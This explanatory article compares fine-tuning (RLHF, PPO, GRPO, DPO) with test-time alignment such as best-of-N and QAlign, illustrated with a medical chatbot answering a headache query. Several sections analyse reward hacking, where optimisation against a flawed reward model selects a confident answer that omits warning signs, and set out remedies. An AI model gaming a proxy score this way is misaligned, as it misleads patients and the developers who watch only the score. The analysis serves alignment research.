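# Test-time alignment and fine-tuning of language models compared, with medical dialogue as the main application

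## What is the difference between aligning a model by training and aligning it at test time?

Alignment means making a language model behave as its developers and users want, which for a chatbot mostly means giving answers that help people and do not harm them. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Test-time alignment, also called inference-time alignment, leaves the weights unchanged. The developer, or even an outside user, steers the output while the model answers, or has the model write several answers and picks one. Researchers have tried both approaches in medical dialogue, where a chatbot talks with patients about symptoms and treatment, and an unhelpful answer is often also unsafe.

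Alignment by training and alignment at test time look quite different in practice, but they are closely related mathematically. A single formula describes the ideal result of the standard kind of fine-tuning, and many test-time methods are designed to reach the same result in a different way.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds more than 50,000 entries, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

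π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Here, "model" means this distribution over possible answers, and aligning the model means moving probability from worse answers to better ones.

After initial training on web text, much of a model's behavior is still left for alignment to change. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that has had no further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush and then adds unrelated calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

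### How training changes the weights

Most training methods begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

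Good example answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The next stage therefore trains a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt and an answer. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the rankings:

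P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The scores remain a noisy proxy, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

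Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the scores. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over the model's own answers and π_ref is the base model, the frozen starting point, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part, and β sets how much that distance counts against the reward.

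The penalty on distance guards against two problems. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that without it the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. This distribution collapse, as they call it, would happen even with a perfect reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mention a more practical problem: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, so a policy that moves far from those answers can collect high scores for bad text.

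Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) divides each token's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old weights, then multiplies this ratio by the token's "advantage", which is how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO clips the ratio, typically to within 10% or 20% of 1, which removes the incentive for any single update to move it further. A separate model, called the critic or value model, estimates the expected outcome, so PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the critic.

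Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group, by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. If all four have the same reward, there is nothing to learn from, which is one reason GRPO needs large groups and a model that already succeeds some of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) applies GRPO to human preferences and keeps the same objective, including the KL penalty against a reference model.

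### The distribution that RLHF aims at

The objective has an exact solution, and deriving it takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt x and write the KL term out in full. RLHF maximises

E[ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

E[ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). That denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over all answers. So let Z(x) be its sum, and define

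p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ p) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the tilted distribution p, which is the base model's probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Suppose someone tells a medical chatbot about a headache that has lasted three days, and the chatbot can give only three answers. Answer A lists common causes and has reward 0. Answer B also lists the warning signs of something serious and has reward 1. Answer C first asks whether the person has any of those signs, then explains when to seek care, and has reward 2.

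| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward), β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1 the fourth column sums to Z ≈ 1.75, and dividing the column by Z gives the tilted probabilities. The best answer, C, becomes four times as likely, but the worst answer is still slightly more common than any other. This distribution is optimal because the objective subtracts the KL divergence, weighted by β, from the average reward. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81 with a KL divergence of 0.25, which leaves a net value of 0.56. A model that always gave answer C would have a reward of 2 and a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), about 3, for a net value of −1, which is worse than the original model's 0.35. A developer who wants answer C more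 often can lower β, and at β = 0.5 it takes the majority.

The tilt is also limited because, for any β, it only multiplies the base model's probabilities. An answer that the base model would never give keeps a probability of zero, and a very rare one needs a very large reward to become common. The base model's coverage is how much probability it already gives to good answers.

### Two ways to use the formula

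Test-time alignment is possible because the right-hand side of the formula contains the base model and the reward, and nothing in it requires new weights. Anyone who can sample from the frozen model and score its answers can, in principle, produce answers from the RLHF optimum without doing any RLHF.

In the three-answer case, for example, we draw an answer from the base model and keep it with probability exp((r − 2)/β), where 2 is the highest possible reward. Otherwise we discard it and draw again. At β = 1, this keeps answer A about 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The kept answers follow the tilted distribution exactly, with probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Getting one answer takes about four draws on average at β = 1 and about ten at β = 0.5, so a stronger tilt requires more sampling.

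A real prompt has far more than three possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Nobody can sum over that many texts to find Z(x), or know the highest reward among them, so every practical method works around this problem. Rafailov and colleagues say the formula is hard to use directly because estimating Z(x) takes so much computation.

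PPO and GRPO get round it by never computing Z(x) and simply climbing towards the optimum by small changes to the weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the algorithm that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, makes it cancel. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it drops out. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

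−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The headache example shows why it works. At β = 1, the tilt multiplied answer B's probability by 1.55 and answer A's by 0.57. The logarithms of those factors differ by 1, the reward gap between the answers. DPO applies this relationship in reverse, treating preferences as reward gaps and adjusting the weights until the probability ratios match those gaps.

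Test-time methods keep π_ref frozen and sample approximately from the tilted distribution. The simplest is best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Others apply the tilt to each token as the model generates it.

Korbak and colleagues describe the relationship in Bayesian terms, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. When statisticians cannot compute a posterior, they can fit a simpler distribution to it (variational inference) or draw samples that resemble it. RLHF takes the first approach, and decoding-time methods take the second. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for use with sampling, to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents, whose weights the experimenter cannot access.

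On this view, alignment can fail in two ways. The target may be bad because the reward fails to capture what people want, or the method may approximate a good target badly. Only the second kind of failure depends on the choice between training and test time. A test-time method that uses a faulty reward model has the same faulty target as RLHF would, so freezing the weights does not by itself prevent reward hacking, where the reward score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Only experiments can determine which approach comes closer to the target with the same resources, since the equivalence does not settle this.

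### The families of test-time methods

Some test-time methods, such as adding an instruction to be cautious to the system prompt, have no explicit reward and therefore no tilted distribution to target. For someone choosing a method, this usually matters less than what access they have to the model, because their level of access rules out whole families of methods.

| Family | What it does | Access needed | Must someone train an auxiliary model? |
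|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting among samples | Draws several answers and returns one | Text only | Usually a reward model |
| Reward-guided decoding | Changes next-token probabilities during generation | Token probabilities | Usually a reward or value model; some variants reuse existing models |
| Activation steering | Adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes | Activations | Usually not, but the direction has to come from example data |
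| Prompting and revision | Adds instructions or examples, or has a model check and rewrite a draft | Text only | Usually not; some revision methods train a separate corrector |

Papers group these methods differently. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort them by whether they act before, during or after decoding (the step-by-step choice of tokens), and rate all the "during" methods as unusable on closed models. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) divides methods into prompting, changing the model's internal states, and decoding algorithms. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, consider only methods that use a reward, and sort them by whether they act on whole answers, segments or single tokens. These groupings overlap heavily, and it matters little which one a reader uses.

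The variants of reward-guided decoding that reuse existing models follow from the DPO algebra. If a developer has two versions of a small model, one from before alignment and one from after, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give each token behaves like a reward for that token. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning, which uses such a pair to steer a third model that has had no alignment training.

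### Where the boundaries lie

"Training-free" methods do not train the model that answers, but they can still depend on other training. Lin and Zhang steer a frozen Llama model of 8 billion parameters (weights) with a reward model of the same size, which had to be trained on collected preferences. Pan and colleagues' survey includes Aligner, a method that trains a separate model to correct the first one's answers. They also concede that the base model must be capable enough to respond to these techniques and may need fine-tuning beforehand. Lin and Zhang's Llama had already been instruction-tuned. Much of the literature thus compares fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus a test-time method, and a fair comparison requires reporting how the base model had already been trained.

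Many current models also use extra computation at test time, with the weights fixed, by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning is normally meant to solve a problem correctly, and developers train models to do it largely by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Srivastava and Aggarwal distinguish alignment, which aims at what people find desirable, from reasoning, which aims at what is valid. They add that the two interact, since better reasoning can reduce false statements. That overlap is considerable for a medical chatbot, but a model can still reason at length towards an answer that no doctor would want a patient to read, so extra reasoning counts as alignment only if something directs it towards helpfulness or safety.

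Despite its name, test-time reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning, because it updates the model's weights. In the procedure that *TTRL* (2025) introduced, the model answers an unlabelled question many times, and the algorithm treats the most common answer as correct. Each sampled answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not, and the algorithm uses these rewards to update the weights. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces wrong votes to two causes. Either the model's most probable answer is wrong, or a small sample happens to produce a different majority. Drawing more samples helps only with the second.

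### Why avoid fine-tuning at all?

Advocates of test-time alignment give four main reasons for using it. All four are empirical claims about practice, and none follows from the mathematics.

The first difference is in the resources each approach needs. Fine-tuning needs data, hardware and people who know how to run it. Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). That was only about 5% of what the initial training of its base model had used, and Pan and colleagues themselves note that fine-tuning needs far fewer resources with modern adapter methods, which train a small add-on to the weights. Test-time methods add computation to every answer, so which approach uses less overall depends on how many answers the model will give.

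The strongest of the four arguments is that some models have closed weights. A hospital that can reach a commercial model only through its text interface cannot run PPO on it or steer its activations, so this argument favours selection, prompting and revision over the other methods in the table.

The evidence that fine-tuning overwrites what a model learned earlier is more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tasks. They called this an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning tends to spare general abilities, citing Tülu 3, whose reinforcement-learning stage used only mathematics prompts and left its other skills intact. Pan and colleagues warn that changing a model's activations at test time can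 also damage its performance on unrelated tasks.

Finally, preferences change over time and differ between people, and retraining a model for each preference is impractical. The formula supports this argument for test-time alignment, because changing r or β requires no new weights. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* cites DeRa, which imitates DPO models at different values of β without retraining for each one, and Amulet, which adapts to a user's preferences during decoding. But the formula does not supply the reward, so someone still has to find out what a particular patient wants from an answer and put it in a form that a decoder can use.

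## Is choosing the best of several answers as good as reinforcement learning?

Best-of-N draws N answers from the base model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, so N is its only setting. It can match or beat reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, given enough compute to generate the samples. It does less well on true quality, because a larger N also makes it more likely to pick an answer that the reward model overrates.

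### What best-of-N does to the probabilities

Write F(y) for the chance that one draw from the base model scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) for the chance that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y. If no two answers share a score, this happens with probability

π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show. In the headache example, answers A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With N = 4, the system returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.70⁴, or 0.24. The probability of B is 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴, or 0.57, and C gets the remaining 0.19.

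Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.35 to 0.945, at a KL divergence of 0.46 from the base model. No method can achieve a higher average reward at a given KL divergence than a tilted distribution. The tilted distribution at this divergence has β near 0.76 and an average reward just under 1.00, so best-of-4 captures about 92% of the possible gain. It falls short because the tilted distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, whereas best-of-4 gives less probability to both the worst answer and the best one.

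Two short formulas describe best-of-N in general:

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

win rate against the base model ≤ N/(N+1)

For N = 16, the formulas give a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural) and a win rate of 94%. The win rate follows from a symmetry argument. If we draw N + 1 answers from the base model, give N to best-of-N and keep one as the opponent, each is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The formula is exact when there are no ties. Ties count as half a win and lower the win rate. In the headache example, many draws are the same answer, so best-of-4 wins only 74% of the time, compared with the formula's 80%.

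Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the model can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is close when each possible answer is so improbable that N draws rarely repeat, which is usually true of long answers but not of answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?" For cases where the bound is loose, they propose an estimator that also uses the base model's probability of the returned answer.

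The 94% win rate comes from the same reward model that selected the answers, so it doesn't show that patients would get better ones. A reward model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would also give best-of-16 a 94% win rate, and patients would get longer answers.

### How close it comes to the theoretical limit

The most direct comparison with reinforcement learning comes from Apple, where Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how much reward any method could gain at a given distance from the base model. They start from the rearranged formula for the tilted distribution p that also underlies DPO:

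r(x,y) = β log(p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Averaging both sides over answers from p gives β·KL(p ‖ π_ref) + β log Z(x). Averaging over answers from the base model gives −β·KL(π_ref ‖ p) + β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes Z(x), and the gain in average reward is exactly

β · [ KL(p ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ p) ]

The sum of the KL divergences in both directions, shown in brackets, is called the Jeffreys divergence. β here is λ in the Apple paper. In the headache example at β = 1, the two KL terms are 0.25 and 0.21, which add up to 0.46, the gain from 0.35 to 0.81. Earlier work had only an upper bound on the gain, which grew with the square root of the KL divergence and held for certain reward distributions.

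The formula involves a distribution that nobody can sample from directly, but the same gain equals the covariance, under the base model, between the reward and the normalised weight exp(r/β)/Z(x). Researchers can therefore estimate it before any training by drawing answers from the base model, scoring them, weighting each by exp(r/β), and subtracting the plain average score from the weighted average. A similar calculation gives the KL divergence. Repeating both for many values of β traces the frontier, which is the highest reward available at each KL divergence. About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

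Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested four methods against this frontier on two tasks. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B on prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to draw out harmful answers. For summarisation, they used the much smaller Pythia-1B on Reddit posts. They tried 13 to 18 combinations of settings for each training algorithm on each task, and varied N from 1 to 10,000. The table gives each method's largest reward gain within the range of distances they studied, and that gain as a share of the estimated limit.

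| Method | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

The PPO figure for summarisation is generous, since the team excluded PPO's two highest runs from the main comparison as too noisy, and the next best reached only 0.187. Across the full range of distances, best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier, while the three trained models stayed well below it. The PPO and GRPO curves varied little across five random seeds on the safety task but more on summarisation.

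This is strong evidence for a narrow claim, but the scores at the far end of the frontier are less informative than they appear in the table. With 10,000 samples, the KL estimate cannot exceed log 10,000, about 9.21, and the safety frontier ends at 9.14. At that point nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, so the result is almost the same as best-of-10,000 by definition. The agreement at smaller N is more informative. The horizontal positions also come from different measurements, because the team used its own estimator for the frontier and Beirami and colleagues' estimator for best-of-N. It does not state how it measured the KL divergence of the trained models.

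The comparison also favours best-of-N for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the training algorithms. DPO trains without the reward model that is later used to score its answers. PPO and GRPO must find one set of weights for all prompts, whereas best-of-N optimises for each prompt separately. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of training, because weights that do well on average can do poorly on an individual prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the models may also have been trained on too few samples per prompt (GRPO used groups of 4 to 64 answers), but they leave the question open.

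Most importantly, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, and as many calls to the reward model, to approach the limit at the high end of the frontier. The team calls this impractical for deployment. A trained model can differ greatly from its base model and still write only one answer per prompt. With 16 samples, best-of-N can move at most 1.84 nats from the base model, however well it does within that range. The experiment also used the same reward model to select answers, train the model and grade the results, with no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the answers became safer.

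### What happens when the reward model is wrong

Suppose the base model can also give the person with the headache a fourth answer, D, which is long and confident, names a single harmless cause and mentions no warning signs. D has probability 0.001, and A's probability falls by the same amount. D's true quality is 0, but the reward model gives it 3 because of its style. The reward model scores every other answer correctly.

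| N | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality | Chance of returning D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.58 | 1.53 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 2.03 | 1.84 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.74 | 63% |

The error hardly matters up to N = 64. By N = 1,000, true quality has fallen to less than half its peak, but the score has kept rising, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. This is reward hacking, which can happen without training or intent if the search is wide enough to find errors in the scoring. Here, an error on one answer in a thousand was enough.

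Real experiments show the same pattern. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) tests several methods from N = 1 to N = 1,024, and best-of-N first raises true reward and then lowers it as N grows. Faria and Smith found the turning point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward model they had trained for that task. It came at a smaller N with a general-purpose reward model. At 1,024 samples, best-of-N averaged 53.5% across five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, while a plain majority vote among the same model's answers, which uses no reward model, averaged 62.3%.

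The same experiment reverses the ranking from Apple. A DPO-trained version of the model, also with 1,024 samples and a vote, averaged 65.6%, 12 points above best-of-N. So best-of-N can beat DPO when a reward model scores the answers but lose to it when they are checked against correct answers. Part of that gap arises because N was well above its best value, but a developer without an answer key does not know what that value is.

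How much this matters depends heavily on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on GSM8K with N = 8,192, using Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model and four reward models. The weakest reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer. The largest, with 7 billion, raised it by 13.1%, even with N this large.

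### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Huang and colleagues also asked how good best-of-N can be in principle when the reward model is imperfect. They measure the reward model's error ε as the root-mean-square gap between its scores and the true rewards, on answers from the base model. They then compare best-of-N with some better model π*, and describe coverage by a coefficient C, the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers from π*. A model that always gave answer C to the headache question would have a coefficient of 1/0.05, or 20. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the true reward that best-of-N loses relative to π* is at most

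C/N + ε·√N

The first term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include an answer as good as one from π*. The second term grows, because more draws are also more likely to include rare answers, on which the reward model had little training data. Changing N therefore trades one term against the other. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N is suboptimal by this analysis, because its loss can be as large as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method loses only about ε when coverage is good. With an error of 0.01, these losses are roughly 0.05 and 0.01.

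A year later, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Block co-wrote both papers. Both results are correct, and they address different questions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model, by true reward |
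| How they measure the reward model's error | Squared gap between predicted and true reward | How often the two disagree about which of two answers is better |
| Best-of-N with the ideal N | Can fall short of the best possible method | Matches it, up to a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

The two papers reach different conclusions mostly because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare answers that carry a large reward. Missing them greatly lowers the average reward but barely changes the win rate, because no answer can contribute more than one win. Sriraman and Block add that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the chosen answer. They say that the two results do not formally contradict each other. When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong,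 the two measures coincide, and both papers find that tuned best-of-N is near-optimal.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is a more natural measure than average reward, since developers train reward models on comparisons and usually test chatbots with comparisons too. This is reasonable for general chat but less convincing for medical dialogue, where win rate counts a missed emergency and a clumsy sentence equally, as one lost comparison each. Average reward can give the missed emergency a hundred times more weight, but only if the reward model has learned to score it that way, and comparisons alone are a poor way to teach this.

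### Ways to limit the damage

This problem is hard to fix by keeping N small, because the right N differs from prompt to prompt and finding it requires a measure of the answers' true quality, which the developer doesn't have. Most proposed remedies therefore control the strength of selection separately from the number of samples, so that drawing more samples does no harm.

Huang and colleagues do this with a pessimistic algorithm. In its target distribution, an answer's weight rises linearly with its score above a threshold and is zero below it. This keeps one overrated answer from crowding out the others, as it can with exponential weights. The algorithm draws N answers, uses their scores to set the threshold so that the weights average 1, and then accepts an answer with probability proportional to its weight. A separate parameter controls how cautious the algorithm is. Huang and colleagues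 prove that it achieves the best possible rate and that its guarantee does not worsen as N grows.

The gains in their experiments were modest. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the pessimistic algorithm ended 0.9% above a single answer, while best-of-N ended 5.6% below. With the strongest, best-of-N gained slightly more over a single answer, 13.1% against 12.4%, and many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The team suspects the differences were small because all its tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which its theory predicts that best-of-N is already near-optimal. *Best-of-Tails* finds that the pessimistic algorithm can also be too conservative and miss real improvements, and reports that a method that adapts between the two reaches a higher peak true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the scores themselves. It uses a model's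 learned features to detect unusual answers, which a reward model is most likely to misjudge, and lowers their scores.

Sriraman and Block offer a simpler fix, in which the system draws N answers, keeps the top 1/M by score, and returns one of those at random. With M = 16 and N = 1,000, it picks from the top 63. In the four-answer example, this returns D about 1.6% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000, and average true quality stays near 1.78 however large N becomes. Their proof covers the general case, but they ran no experiments, and someone still has to choose M.

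This fix relies on the same distribution that a system produces by sampling until an answer reaches a fixed score, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If one base answer in 16 reaches that score, the system needs 16 draws on average, wins 97% of comparisons with the base model and moves 2.77 nats from it. Best-of-16 also uses 16 draws, but wins 94% and moves at most 1.84 nats. Rewind-and-repeat therefore gains more reward per sample than best-of-N, but less per unit of distance from the base model.

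### Sampling from the RLHF target itself

QAlign, the method that Faria and Smith propose, aims at the tilted distribution directly. It builds a chain of answers by a procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes and accepts or rejects each one. The chain starts with an ordinary answer from the base model and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer y.
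2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending, which gives a new answer y′.
3. Move to y′ with probability min{1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/β) · |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. Otherwise keep y.

If a new answer has the same length as the old one and scores higher, it always replaces it. If it scores half a point lower, it replaces the old one 37% of the time at β = 0.5. The rule compares two answers to the same prompt, so the unknown sum Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. The method also needs no token probabilities, so it would work through any interface that lets a user supply the beginning of an answer, although Faria and Smith tested only open models.

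As QAlign's chain grows longer, the distribution of its answers converges to the tilted distribution for the chosen β. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions about how scores are distributed, best-of-N resembles a tilted distribution whose β shrinks roughly as σ/√(2 log N), where σ is the spread of the scores. Drawing more samples therefore changes the distribution that best-of-N approximates, shifting it further toward high-scoring answers.

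QAlign takes a majority vote over the answers in the chain when a question has a definite answer. For open-ended questions, it returns the answer that overlaps most in wording with the others. It does not select an answer by highest score in either case. The results below are for 1,024 samples from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, with β = 0.5.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | QAlign | DPO model with voting |
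|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 31.6 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 74.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign's lead over DPO comes from two of the five benchmarks. DPO was ahead by less than a point on the other three. Test-time sampling therefore seems to have roughly matched preference training here, when both could use 1,024 samples per question and the compute used to train DPO was not counted. QAlign more clearly beat best-of-N with the same reward model and number of samples. Some of that margin must come from voting, which already beat best-of-N without any reward, so the result is hard to apply to a conversation about symptoms, where there is seldom a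 final answer to vote on.

QAlign also keeps the faulty target. In the four-answer example at β = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives D a probability of 7%, so even a perfect sampler would return D 7% of the time. More computation neither worsens the hacking nor removes it.

### Averaging several reward models

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, the average should have smaller errors. Suppose one of four models gives answer D a score of 3, while the others correctly give it 0. The average is 0.75, so D now ranks below B and C.

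Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the reward models are independent and correct on average, the true reward from aligning to their mean approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n for n models. If the models share a bias, the result still converges, but to the wrong target. The proof concerns the tilted distribution, so it applies to both RLHF and samplers like QAlign. They ran no ensemble experiments but cite earlier ones. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles do not eliminate it, because the models "herd" towards the same errors.

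The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors, since developers often train them all from one base model on one dataset. Some errors come from the data. Suppose the raters compared helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. A Bradley–Terry reward model could then fit every comparison perfectly and still rate all refusals far too high or too low relative to helpful answers, because no comparison determines the gap between the two groups. Training more models on the same comparisons would add no information about that gap.

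### Is hacking worse at test time than in RLHF?

RLHF has the same weakness, since it optimizes the same reward. Lowering β has an effect like raising N. In the four-answer example, D's probability under the tilted distribution rises from 7% at β = 0.5 to 50% at β = 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss in true reward depends on exp(error/β), where the error is the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, so halving β squares this factor.

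Unlike the tilted distribution, best-of-N can never make an answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, however highly the reward model scores it. At N = 16, a mistake with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 stays below 16 in 1,000. The tilt at β = 0.25 makes D about 500 times as likely. Best-of-N with a moderate N is therefore a fairly conservative form of optimisation. The alarming results come from N in the hundreds or thousands, which few chatbot operators could afford.

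Mistakes are also easier to undo at test time. An operator who notices a problem can lower N before the next question, while a team that has trained the problem into the weights needs an earlier checkpoint or another training run. But large RLHF projects routinely correct the reward model. Faria and Smith describe how developers alternate between training the model and collecting new human preferences on its latest answers, so the reward model keeps learning from the kind of text the policy now produces. Someone running best-of-N could also collect ratings on the selected answers and retrain the reward model, but the methods above use a fixed one.

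### Answers the base model almost never gives

Even a perfect reward model can only choose among the answers the base model generates, which is called the coverage limit. If the base model gives a certain answer with probability q, then N draws include it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For answer C in the headache example, with q = 0.05, that is 56% at N = 16. An answer that turns up once in a million draws needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of appearing. Huang and colleagues show that poor coverage also makes errors in the reward model more harmful. For any method that works by sampling and scoring, there are cases where the loss is at least ¼·√C·ε, where ε is the reward model's error and C is larger when the base model covers the good answers less well.

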